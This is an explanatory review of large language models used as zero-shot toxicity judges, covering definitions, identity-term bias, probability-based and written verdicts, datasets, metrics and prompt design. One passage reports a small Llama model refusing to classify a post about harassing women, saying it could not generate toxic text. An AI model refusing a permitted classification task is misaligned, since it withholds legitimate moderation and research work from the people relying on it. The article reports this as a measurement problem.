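# Large language models as zero-shot toxicity judges: prompts, demographic framing and the reliability of their explanations

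## What does it mean to use a language model as a toxicity judge?

Toxicity detection means deciding whether a piece of text, usually an online comment, is rude, hateful or demeaning. Platforms use it to choose which comments to hide or send to a human moderator, and researchers use it to measure abuse across millions of posts. For most of the past decade, they relied on classifiers, programs trained on thousands of comments that people had labelled. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have instead learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text they receive, so a user can paste in a comment and ask whether it is toxic. A model that does this from an instruction alone, with no labelled examples, is a zero-shot judge.

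### Toxicity, offensive language and hate speech

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the Perspective API, a free online service that scores comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, define a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. A comment can meet one condition without the other, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw's annotation scheme required only one of them. They also cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, which is a problem for a definition that ties toxicity to people leaving.

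Offensive language is a loose term for insults, slurs and vulgarity, whoever the target is. Hate speech is a narrower term for attacks on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sex. International human rights law has no agreed definition of hate speech. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* includes any "pejorative or discriminatory language" about people on the basis of who they are. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) uses a stricter definition, which requires hatred towards a group or an intent to humiliate or insult its members. A profane insult aimed at one person can therefore be toxic without being hate speech.

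The same comment can be harmless, offensive or hateful under different definitions, so a judge that answers "toxic" is right or wrong only relative to one of them. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) opens with the example "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which most listeners take to imply that women candidates are less qualified. The comment isn't rude and few people would leave a discussion over it, so it probably isn't toxic under Jigsaw's definition. Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether a post could be offensive to anyone, and by that test it probably is offensive. Davidson and colleagues' definition of hate speech probably excludes it, because it expresses no hatred and its intent is unclear. But it fits the definition of implicit hate speech in *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), which covers coded or indirect language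 that disparages a protected group, including statements implying that one group is inferior to another.

### Trained classifiers and the identity-term error

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Dixon and colleagues trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had marked as toxic or not. The network was given no definition of toxicity. Training strengthened whatever features separated toxic comments from the rest, including the word "gay", which appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About one comment in ten was toxic (9.6% in the held-out test set), so Bayes' rule implies that more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58). Giving comments with the word a high score therefore helped the network match the labels, and early versions gave a high toxicity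 score even to "I am a gay man", a sentence that only states the speaker's identity.

Microsoft's *(De)ToxiGen* notes that the harmless examples in older datasets rarely mention minority groups, while many of the toxic ones contain slurs. Classifiers trained on such data flag neutral mentions of a group and miss hostility that doesn't include a slur, like the comment about hiring women.

Dixon and colleagues made the training data more balanced by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that contained the affected words. This reduced the bias with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, then compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had corrected in this way. They measured how often the model scored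 a harmless sentence containing a given identity word below a toxic sentence without that word. For "homosexual", the first version did so 43% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance, and the sixth did so 91% of the time. They found still more bias when they used real comments instead of artificial test sentences. Changing the architecture did not remove the problem either. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes earlier findings that a classifier based on BERT, a Google language model that researchers have adapted to many such tasks, gave too much weight to identity words and too little to the words around them.

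### Judging from an instruction alone

A zero-shot judge uses no labelled comments. The user writes something like "Does the following comment contain toxic content? Answer yes or no", adds the comment, and takes the model's answer as the verdict. The user can also ask for a rationale, an explanation of the verdict. Whether the rationale convinces people (its plausibility) is separate from whether it reports what led to the verdict (its faithfulness).

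*Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (Wang and Chang, 2022) explains why zero-shot prompting might avoid the identity-term error. A model that is never trained on toxicity labels has less opportunity to learn a false link between those labels and the names of minority groups. It should also be better at detecting hostility that contains no telltale keywords, and a new definition of toxicity requires only a new instruction, not retraining.

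The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. Wang and Chang presume that models can judge toxicity because their training text contains both toxic language and people's comments about it. That text also contains group names alongside abuse, so removing the labels removes only one source of the association. Modern chat models are also trained on human feedback, which is another source of people's judgements about acceptable speech. Whether the error persists in zero-shot judges therefore has to be measured and can't be inferred from their design.

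Such judges already have three main uses. The first is moderation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that screen most posts with small, fast models and reserve large language models for grey areas such as sarcasm, because running a large model on every post costs too much. Language models also draft explanations for users who appeal a decision. The second use is data annotation, in which language models label comments that developers then use to train cheaper classifiers. The third is evaluating other models, in which they score what a chatbot writes or choose between two of its answers so that developers can train on the choice. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shift away from human annotators to the cost of human labels and the models' improving performance.

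Perspective's closure makes these questions more pressing. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the end of service and cites falling demand for a standalone tool as AI capabilities have grown. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one user asks whether to switch to a general language model and another answers yes. Researchers face the same choice. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models or probe their safety, and another 29 that used it to filter training text. They describe a loop in which one tool labelled and filtered the data and graded the resulting models, so that its errors looked like correct answers. Using a language model both to label training data and to grade the models trained on it could create the same loop.

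### Four places where a group can enter

A demographic group can enter a toxicity judgment at four points, and people often mix these up when they ask about bias. The comment about hiring women can illustrate each one.

| Where the group enters | Instruction to the judge | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction names the target group | "Does this comment demean women?" | "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." |
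| The instruction gives the judge a profile | "Answer as a 60-year-old Black woman would. Is this comment toxic?" | "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." |
| The comment mentions a group | "Is this comment toxic?" | "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more immigrants." |
| The prompt identifies the speaker | "A woman who chairs a hiring committee wrote this comment. Is it toxic?" | "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." |

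When a different prompt changes the verdict, what the change means depends on the kind of prompt. A prompt that names a group directs the judge towards a particular kind of harm. It may bring out a stereotype that a general question misses, or it may only make the judge more likely to answer yes. Wang and Chang believed that most of the hate speech in one dataset targeted Black people, so their prompt for it asked specifically about insults to Black people. A moderator of live comments usually doesn't know in advance which group most of the hate speech will target.

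Giving the judge a profile is called sociodemographic prompting. It is meant to change the verdict, because people from different groups read comments differently. The method works if the new verdict matches what people with that profile actually say, and a difference from the default verdict is only weak evidence of that.

An identity swap keeps the instruction fixed and changes only the group named in the comment. This is the most direct test for the identity-term error, and a changed verdict is normally a warning sign. The result is easiest to interpret with sentences like those Dixon and colleagues built from templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", which are harmless whichever group is named. The comment about hiring is harder to interpret because replacing "women" with "men" largely removes the familiar stereotype behind it, so a milder verdict might be correct.

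Information about the speaker can also change the right answer. Sap and colleagues recorded whether the author of a post seemed to belong to the group it mentioned, since a reclaimed slur or a self-deprecating joke reads differently when the same words come from an outsider. Perspective accepted only the text, and Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as well. The speaker's identity is easy to confuse with the judge's profile. "A woman wrote this" and "answer as a woman would" both mention a woman, but the first describes the comment's author and the second describes its reader. A comment that opens with "As a woman, I think…" adds to the confusion because it both mentions a group and identifies the speaker.

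### The test sets

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from six datasets, which differ considerably in their definitions of toxicity and in who judged the text.

HateXplain (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three workers on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and named its targets, and annotators highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. The Social Bias Inference Corpus of Sap and colleagues contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Three crowdworkers from the United States or Canada judged each post's offensiveness and wrote down any stereotype it implied. For the Implicit Hate corpus, ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets from American hate groups. Three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit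 hate or not hate, and trained research assistants then sorted the implicit cases by type.

Borkan and colleagues released 1.8 million comments from online forums, usually called CivilComments. Crowd raters scored them on a scale from "Not Toxic" to "Very Toxic" and marked the identities mentioned in about 450,000 of them. *ToxiGen* (2022) contains some 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, generated by a language model. Each sentence is labelled according to whether the examples that prompted it were toxic or neutral, and people checked only a sample. These labels can be wrong. Microsoft reports that, with the ordinary generation method, neutral prompts gave non-toxic text 95.2% of the time, but toxic prompts gave toxic text only 67.7% of the time. HateCheck, by Paul Röttger and colleagues (2021), consists of short sentences that the researchers wrote to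 test one behaviour at a time, such as whether a system wrongly flags someone who quotes hate speech to condemn it. The researchers labelled each sentence as they wrote it, and annotators then checked the label.

### Counting errors

Imagine a judge that reads 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic according to the human labels.

| | Judge answers "toxic" | Judge answers "harmless" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
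| Toxic comments | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that the judge misses, which here is 30 of 100, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, which here is 45 of 900, or 5%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class. For the toxic class, precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic (70/115 = 0.61), and recall is the share of toxic comments that the judge flags (70/100 = 0.70), so F1 is 2 × 0.61 × 0.70 / (0.61 + 0.70) = 0.65. F1 for the harmless class is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.80.

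Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is higher, at 92.5%, but is misleading when one class dominates. A judge that answered "harmless" to everything would have 90% accuracy here but a macro-F1 of only 0.47. Wang and Chang dropped accuracy for this reason.

Macro-F1 also doesn't show whether errors fall disproportionately on comments about one group. Suppose 100 of the 900 harmless comments mention gay people, and 25 of the 45 false alarms are among them. The false positive rate is then 25% for comments that mention gay people and 2.5% for the others, but macro-F1 is still 0.80 because it doesn't depend on how the false alarms are distributed. Dixon and colleagues therefore compute error rates separately for each identity word and add up their absolute differences from the overall rate.

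The share of comments that a judge flags can't replace these error rates. In CivilComments, raters found 8% of all comments toxic but 28% of those that mention homosexuality, so even a judge that always agreed with the raters would flag comments that mention homosexuality far more often.

### What a "correct" label is

All these measures treat the human label as correct, but human annotators disagree a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports 0.42 for its labels. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, pairs of workers agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time. In the Implicit Hate corpus, all three workers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets. In Davidson and colleagues' data,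 a majority of coders labelled 5% of the tweets as hate speech, but all coders did so for only 1.3%.

Some errors in human labels come from carelessness. Davidson and colleagues' coders marked a tweet as hate speech for calling the name of the Washington Redskins football team racist. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a closer check of HateXplain, in which a trained classifier disagreed with the human label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged the label itself problematic in 335, so at least one in six test labels was open to question. This is not an error rate for the whole dataset, because they reviewed only the disagreements.

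Even better annotators would still disagree about some comments, partly because a sentence shown on its own leaves out who is speaking and to whom, so readers make different assumptions. Annotators also have their own sense of what is serious. Davidson and colleagues' coders, for example, tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. And annotators are rarely representative of the people the comments concern. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 82% of the annotators were White and 4% were Black.

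A "correct" label is usually the majority vote of about three people who applied one definition to a sentence without its context. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a toxicity score should reflect how far people agree, so that contested cases stay visible. Language-model judges may instead hide disagreement. Radharapu and colleagues found that models which gave balanced answers to open questions tended to pick a side when acting as judges, even on matters that divide people, although the study did not test toxicity. If three annotators split two to one over the comment about hiring women, the dataset can give it the same label as if all three had agreed. Macro-F1 then treats contradicting the split vote the same as contradicting a unanimous one, even though the judge in the first case still agrees with one annotator and is less likely to have made a mistake.

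## How is a verdict obtained from the model?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one, usually from among the most likely. Researchers can therefore get a verdict by reading the model's written answer or by looking at the probabilities directly. The first zero-shot toxicity judges relied on probabilities because models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 had only learned to continue text and often didn't answer questions. Most recent judges give a written answer.

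### Self-diagnosis: asking a yes/no question

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, asked language models about text that language models had written, and called the procedure self-diagnosis. Their prompt put the text in quotation marks and added "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?" and then "Answer:". For toxicity, the question asked about rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language instead. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

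p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose the model is judging the comment "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.09 (invented numbers). The formula leaves out the remaining 0.85, which belongs to other continuations such as "It" or "Maybe". The score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 0.40, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the verdict is "not toxic". Without this division, even a blatant threat might score below 0.5 because so much of the probability goes to other words.

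The cut-off can be a value other than 0.5. Schick and colleagues chose theirs using 2,000 labelled examples, so their accuracy figures depend on labelled data even though the models weren't trained on it.

The test covered six attributes, including toxicity, threats and profanity. For each one, it used the 10,000 GPT-2-generated sentences that Perspective scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest. The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed with Perspective 72.7% of the time on average, and an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 agreed 87.3% of the time. The test was fairly easy because it left out the middle of the range, and Perspective supplied the "correct" answers. It shows that larger models could tell the extremes apart, but not how they would do on comments that divide human readers. The method was also fragile,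 since removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt severely reduced accuracy for almost all the models.

The formula is still used in classifiers trained specifically for safety. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes an image-moderation model from Google, adds two adjustments. The first is a temperature that divides the log probabilities before the comparison, so a temperature of 2 would move the 0.40 above to 0.45. The second is a small constant added to both the "Yes" and "No" terms, which also pulls the result towards 0.5.

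### Generative classification: asking how probable the comment is

Wang and Chang turned the question round. They measured how probable the comment itself is after the instruction "Write a text that contains…", followed by a description of toxic content, and again after "Write a text that doesn't contain…". They call this generative classification, although the model doesn't generate anything. It reads the comment token by token, and the software records how probable the model considered each token before seeing it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score:

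s = log P(token 1 | instruction) + log P(token 2 | instruction, token 1) + …

With s₁ for the "contains" instruction and s₂ for its negation, the probability that the comment is toxic is

p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Suppose the comment about hiring women scores −42.1 after the first instruction and −43.0 after the second. Both probabilities are tiny, as they would be for any particular sentence, but the verdict depends only on the difference of 0.9. The comment is e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 times as probable after the "contains" instruction, so p = 1 / (1 + e^−0.9) = 0.71 and the verdict is "toxic". A rare word lowers both scores by a similar amount, so it has little effect on the difference.

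By Bayes' rule, the 0.71 is the probability that the comment is toxic only if toxic and harmless comments are equally common. If one comment in ten is toxic, the same scores give odds of 2.46 × 1/9 = 0.27, which is a probability of 0.21. Length also distorts the result, because the score is a sum over tokens. If each token adds 0.05 in favour of the "contains" instruction, a comment of 10 tokens gets p = 0.62 and one of 100 tokens gets 0.99, though the longer one may be no more hostile.

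Wang and Chang also tried a version with unlabelled examples. They drew a few posts at random from the same source, placed each in turn before the comment, and summed the resulting scores. The examples show the model what posts from that source look like, but not which of them are toxic.

### What Wang and Chang found

The comparison used the Social Bias Inference Corpus, HateXplain and Civility, a set of social media posts with offensiveness labels from a 2019 research competition. The yes/no and generative methods both used the large version of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. The scores are macro-F1.

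| Method | Social Bias Inference Corpus | HateXplain | Civility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| List of toxic words | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Yes/no question | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Generative, no examples | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Generative, unlabelled examples | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Wang and Chang conclude that the generative method is better. They suggest that a whole comment gives the model more chances to distinguish toxic from harmless text than a single "Yes" or "No" does, and that scoring a comment resembles the way GPT-2 was trained. The table only partly supports their conclusion. Without examples, the generative method did better than the yes/no question on HateXplain, clearly worse on Civility and about the same on the third dataset. The consistent improvement came from adding unlabelled examples, which the yes/no method didn't receive. The examples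 also seem to have made the model more likely to label comments toxic. On Civility, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.50 for the toxic class but fell from 0.77 to 0.64 for the harmless class.

None of these scores would be good enough for moderation. A plain word list did best on Civility, and Wang and Chang attribute this to the dataset's creators having collected posts by keyword. The model's mistakes included passing a joke about Black people picking cotton and flagging an automatic server notice of a failed login.

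The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of method. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, asking whether the text showed "intentional offensiveness or toxicity" scored 0.55, while a question that listed six adjectives, from "rude" to "disrespectful", scored 0.35. On HateXplain, "Write a text that contains ethnic slur or insults black people" scored 0.54, compared with 0.43 for "hatespeech" and 0.39 for "offensive or toxic content".

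Wang and Chang tailored this prompt to a dataset whose hate speech they believed mostly targeted Black people, so it gave the model information about the answers. The result therefore doesn't establish that naming a group generally helps a model recognise hate speech. For example, a judge that caught 60 of 70 hateful posts about Black people but only 5 of 30 about other groups would find 65% of the hate speech in a dataset with that mix. On a platform where only 20 of every 100 hateful posts target Black people, the same judge would find about 30%. It might also flag harmless posts that mention Black people, which macro-F1 wouldn't reveal.

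The two prompts also differ in several ways, since the better one mentions slurs, insults and Black people, and the worse one mentions none of them. On Civility, adding mentions of ethnic slurs and insults to a prompt about "other people" raised the score from 0.42 to 0.48 without naming any group, so more concrete wording may explain some of the gain on HateXplain too. Separating these explanations would require scoring posts about each group separately, or naming the target of each post, as Roy and colleagues did with newer models in 2023.

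### What changed with instruction-tuned models

Developers now train language models further on many tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning), so that the models answer a question instead of continuing the text. In *Respectful or Toxic?*, Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023) compared two early instruction-tuned models with older models, BERT and its relatives, on eight hate speech datasets. For the older models, they appended "This text is" to the post and checked whether "respectful" or "toxic" was the more probable next word. They told the instruction-tuned models to classify the text as respectful or toxic.

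On HateXplain, the older models had macro-F1 scores between 0.21 and 0.52, and the instruction-tuned mT0 scored 0.57. FLAN-T5, also instruction-tuned, scored 0.67, higher than Perspective (0.59) and a classifier trained on HateXplain itself (0.60). However, FLAN-T5 had already been trained to detect toxic language, so it wasn't strictly a zero-shot judge. mT0's score is probably a better guide to what instruction tuning alone achieved at the time.

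Instruction tuning also made the probabilities harder to interpret. A chat model may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, so the probabilities at its first word may not match the answer it goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured this on multiple-choice opinion questions by comparing the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused part of the mismatch. Shuffling the options also changed the written answers less than the first-token choices in five of six models. These models are old, and the mismatch shrank with model size, so it is probably smaller today.

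Toxic comments are likely to provoke refusals. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) describes a small Llama model that was asked whether a post saying women deserve harassment was toxic, and replied that it could not generate toxic text. The yes/no formula would still have produced a number for this post, but that number would not have shown that the model refused.

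### What is lost without probabilities

Many commercial models no longer provide log probabilities. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's models lists them as unsupported with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off return some probabilities but also server errors. A user of Google's models writes in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can still read all its probabilities.

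If the model only writes "yes" or "no", a comment with p = 0.51 gets the same answer as one with p = 0.99. A platform then can't send borderline cases to human moderators, or raise the cut-off when the judge flags too much. If naming a different group moved p from 0.55 to 0.95, researchers would also miss the change, because the written answer would be "yes" both times.

Written scores lose information too. Suppose a judge rates toxicity from 1 to 5 and assigns probabilities of 0.40 to 3, 0.35 to 4 and 0.25 to 5. If the software picks the most likely token, the written score is 3, but the average of the distribution is 3.85. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) examines ways of using this distribution and cites earlier work suggesting that the average represents the model's judgment better than the most likely score.

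One substitute is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Seven "toxic" verdicts out of ten give an estimated probability of 0.7, but with so few repeats the true figure could easily be 0.5 or 0.85, and ten repeats take ten times as many queries as a single verdict. Another substitute, which needs fewer queries, is to ask the model to state its confidence. The model writes this number as part of its answer, however, and it may not match how often the model is right.

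### Labels, scores and rationales in a fixed format

A typical prompt today contains a definition of toxicity or a list of forbidden content, the comment, and a format for the answer. The usual format is JSON, a list of named fields that a program can read. A judge's answer about the hiring comment might be:

`{"toxic": true, "score": 3, "rationale": "Implies that women are less qualified."}`

Some research prompts ask for much less. The one in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists six kinds of toxic content and allows only the digit 0 or 1 as an answer. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) offers four lettered answers based on Jigsaw's definition, including "Hard to say". *CARE* (2026) asks for a score from 0 to 9 and tells the judge to focus on the comment's literal wording, so the comment about hiring would probably score low. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data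 Generation* (2026), the judge gives a score from 1 to 5 and, if the score is at least 3, quotes the seven consecutive words that best justify it.

Scores of this kind can come close to human ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences and return the scores as JSON. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average scores differed from the human average by 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 for Perspective. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Perspective, because its score is the probability that a comment is toxic, not a rating of how toxic it is. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in an average, and most of the judges were off by more than half a point on individual sentences.

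Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers who use Claude, asks the model for a verdict, the categories violated and an explanation. The explanation is optional and only for violations, so a moderator gets no explanation when the judge misses a hateful comment. This may be to limit cost. For a platform with a billion short posts a month, Anthropic estimates that output from its cheap Haiku 5.5 model would cost $750, assuming the model flags 3% of posts and writes 50 tokens for each. At the same price, 50 tokens for every post would cost $25,000.

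A second version of the prompt replaces the yes/no verdict with a risk level from 0 to 3, based on the model's confidence that the message needs moderating. This mixes up confidence and severity. For example, it isn't clear whether a mild insult that certainly breaks the rules should get a higher number than an ambiguous remark that might be a death threat.

The program that reads the judge's answer can also introduce errors. In *TriEval* (2026), which scores chatbot responses from 0 to 1, the code records 0.1 whenever it can't find a number in the judge's reply. If the judge refuses to score a vile response, the code therefore records that response as nearly harmless. The code also treats any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "inappropriate" as a refusal and gives it 0.05 without consulting the judge. An insult that starts with "I'm sorry, but" would therefore score 0.05.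 It is safer to record unreadable answers separately and report how many there were.

### Does it matter whether the rationale comes before the label?

Existing prompts differ on whether the verdict or the explanation comes first. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services put the verdict first, as does the toxicity prompt in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*. *SMARTER* (2025), also on toxicity detection, puts the explanation first. Because a model generates text from left to right, a label that follows an explanation depends on that explanation. For example, the label "toxic" becomes more likely if the model has just written that the hiring comment "implies women are less qualified".

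Experiments on other tasks show that a model's answer can change considerably depending on whether it gives its reasons before or after the answer. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 rated dialogues at 5.34 on average when it gave its reasons first and at 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), three open models made choices about affordable housing, either directly or with a rationale before or after the choice. Compared with answering directly, writing the rationale first changed between 21% and 35% of the choices, while writing it afterwards changed 1% and 4% for two of the models and 21% for the third.

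Asking for a rationale can change the label even when the rationale comes after it, because the request is already in the prompt when the model chooses the label. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) isolates this effect in a model that identifies cell types. Adding a line that asked for a rationale after the label changed the label's wording for 30.5% of 2,000 cells, and the cell type itself for 18.2%. A toxicity judge asked to explain its labels afterwards may therefore give different verdicts from one asked only for labels.

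It is less clear whether verdicts are more accurate when they come before or after the explanation. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports better agreement with human ratings when the score came first. The answers also shrank from about 150 tokens to 10 because the judge no longer had to explain its score. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), the order made a significant difference for GPT-4 on three datasets, mostly in favour of putting the label first, but made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5. However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation that preceded the verdict often made weaker judges much worse on hard cases, while a few of the strongest did about as well or slightly better.

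None of these experiments measured toxicity verdicts, so a developer would have to test both orders on labelled comments. The order may matter less with reasoning models, because they work through the comment before writing the first field. A rationale placed after the label is then a second account of a verdict the model has already reached.

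## How much does the wording of the instruction matter?

A good judge should sometimes change its verdict when a new prompt defines toxicity differently. But if the verdict changes when the prompt is only rephrased, at least one of the two answers is probably wrong, unless the comment is borderline. A table of scores doesn't show whether the prompt's definition of toxicity changed or only its wording.

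### One comment under three definitions

Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, gave an early version of ChatGPT a comment from an argument about vaccination. The comment ended, "Your level of basic intelligence is extremely low." They asked whether it was hateful, offensive or toxic, and defined each term. ChatGPT answered that the comment was not hateful, because it attacked one person's intelligence and not a group. It judged the comment offensive, which the prompt defined as hurtful, derogatory or obscene, and toxic under Jigsaw's definition because the insult might drive readers away.

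All three answers are right. If a researcher replaced Jigsaw's definition with the one for hate speech, the verdict would change from yes to no even though the judge had made no mistake. Of the 3,470 comments that Li and colleagues analysed, ChatGPT labelled 924 toxic but not hateful, so switching between those two definitions would change more than a quarter of its verdicts.

ChatGPT also stretched some definitions. One comment dismissed a news report as "completely false #fakenews". ChatGPT labeled the comment toxic, with the explanation that the hashtag discredits the report and discourages discussion. Many readers would call it ordinary disagreement.

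### Building a definition from parts

Published definitions differ in many ways at once, so comparing two of them doesn't show which difference matters. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform policies, official documents and chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. They wrote a fixed phrase for most elements, so they could add or remove one without changing the rest of the prompt.

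The simplest definition describes content that conveys "malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual", which Melis and colleagues treat as offensive language. Their base definition of hate speech adds that the attack is motivated by characteristics that members of the group share. Some other elements expand on part of the base definition, for example by listing kinds of hostile content or by including people the speaker only believes belong to the group. Others add new information, such as the possible consequences of hate speech, a note that it can be implicit, or an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions.

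They tested the definitions on three fairly small models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Flan-T5-XL. They used HateCheck and samples of the same size from two other datasets: Learning from the Worst, which contains difficult examples created using both people and models, and Measuring Hate Speech, which contains real social media posts. The scores are macro-F1.

| Test set | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Base definition | Best of 17 built definitions |
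|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama 3 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Learning from the Worst | Llama 3 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Learning from the Worst | Mistral | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Learning from the Worst | Flan-T5 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
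| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

In five of the nine rows, a dataset's own definition did worse than no definition, even though it describes what the labels are supposed to mean. The last column is too favourable to definitions, because it reports the best of 17, chosen on the same posts used to compute the score. Even so, giving no definition scored best in three rows. One of these is Llama 3 on HateCheck, where Melis and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen the test sentences in training.

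Only Flan-T5 benefited consistently. Mistral gained most from a definition that listed protected characteristics, described the consequences of hate speech and mentioned irony, stereotypes and coded language. Adding a definition mostly changed the kind of error Llama 3 made. It missed less hate speech but flagged more harmless sentences, which it already did often in HateCheck. A platform might accept this if humans review every flagged comment, but probably not if it deletes them automatically.

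Individual clauses had roughly the intended effect. Adding an exception for attacks on personality or opinions reduced Mistral's error rate on HateCheck's misleading harmless sentences from 35% to 23%. But its macro-F1 across all of HateCheck fell from 0.79 to 0.76, so the clause must have made it less accurate on other sentences. Some errors were much harder to correct. Llama 3 misjudged 94% of the sentences that counter hate speech, such as one calling anybody who says "I hate gay people" a bigot.

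Measuring Hate Speech's own definition contains the same elements as the base definition in different words. Llama 3 scored 0.74 with one and 0.71 with the other. This 0.03 difference is about as large as the model's gain on this dataset from the best additional elements, so some of the apparent effects of content in the table may come from phrasing.

### An earlier and more favourable result

Koh, Kim and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *Can LLMs Recognize Toxicity?* (2024). Their metric, LATTE, prompts the model with a definition of toxicity suited to the dataset and instructions to reason step by step and give a score from 0 to 1. They tested it on ParaDetox, a set of short posts in which toxicity means profanity, and Prosocial Dialogue, a set of conversations about problematic behaviour. With GPT-4 as the judge, LATTE reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the best of four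 trained classifiers. Including the definition improved detection in all but one comparison, where it made no difference.

The results may differ because Koh and colleagues used much larger models and because their datasets define "toxic" in unusual ways. A model can probably identify hate speech reasonably well without a definition, but it cannot infer from the word "toxic" that one dataset counts only profanity and another counts dangerous behaviour.

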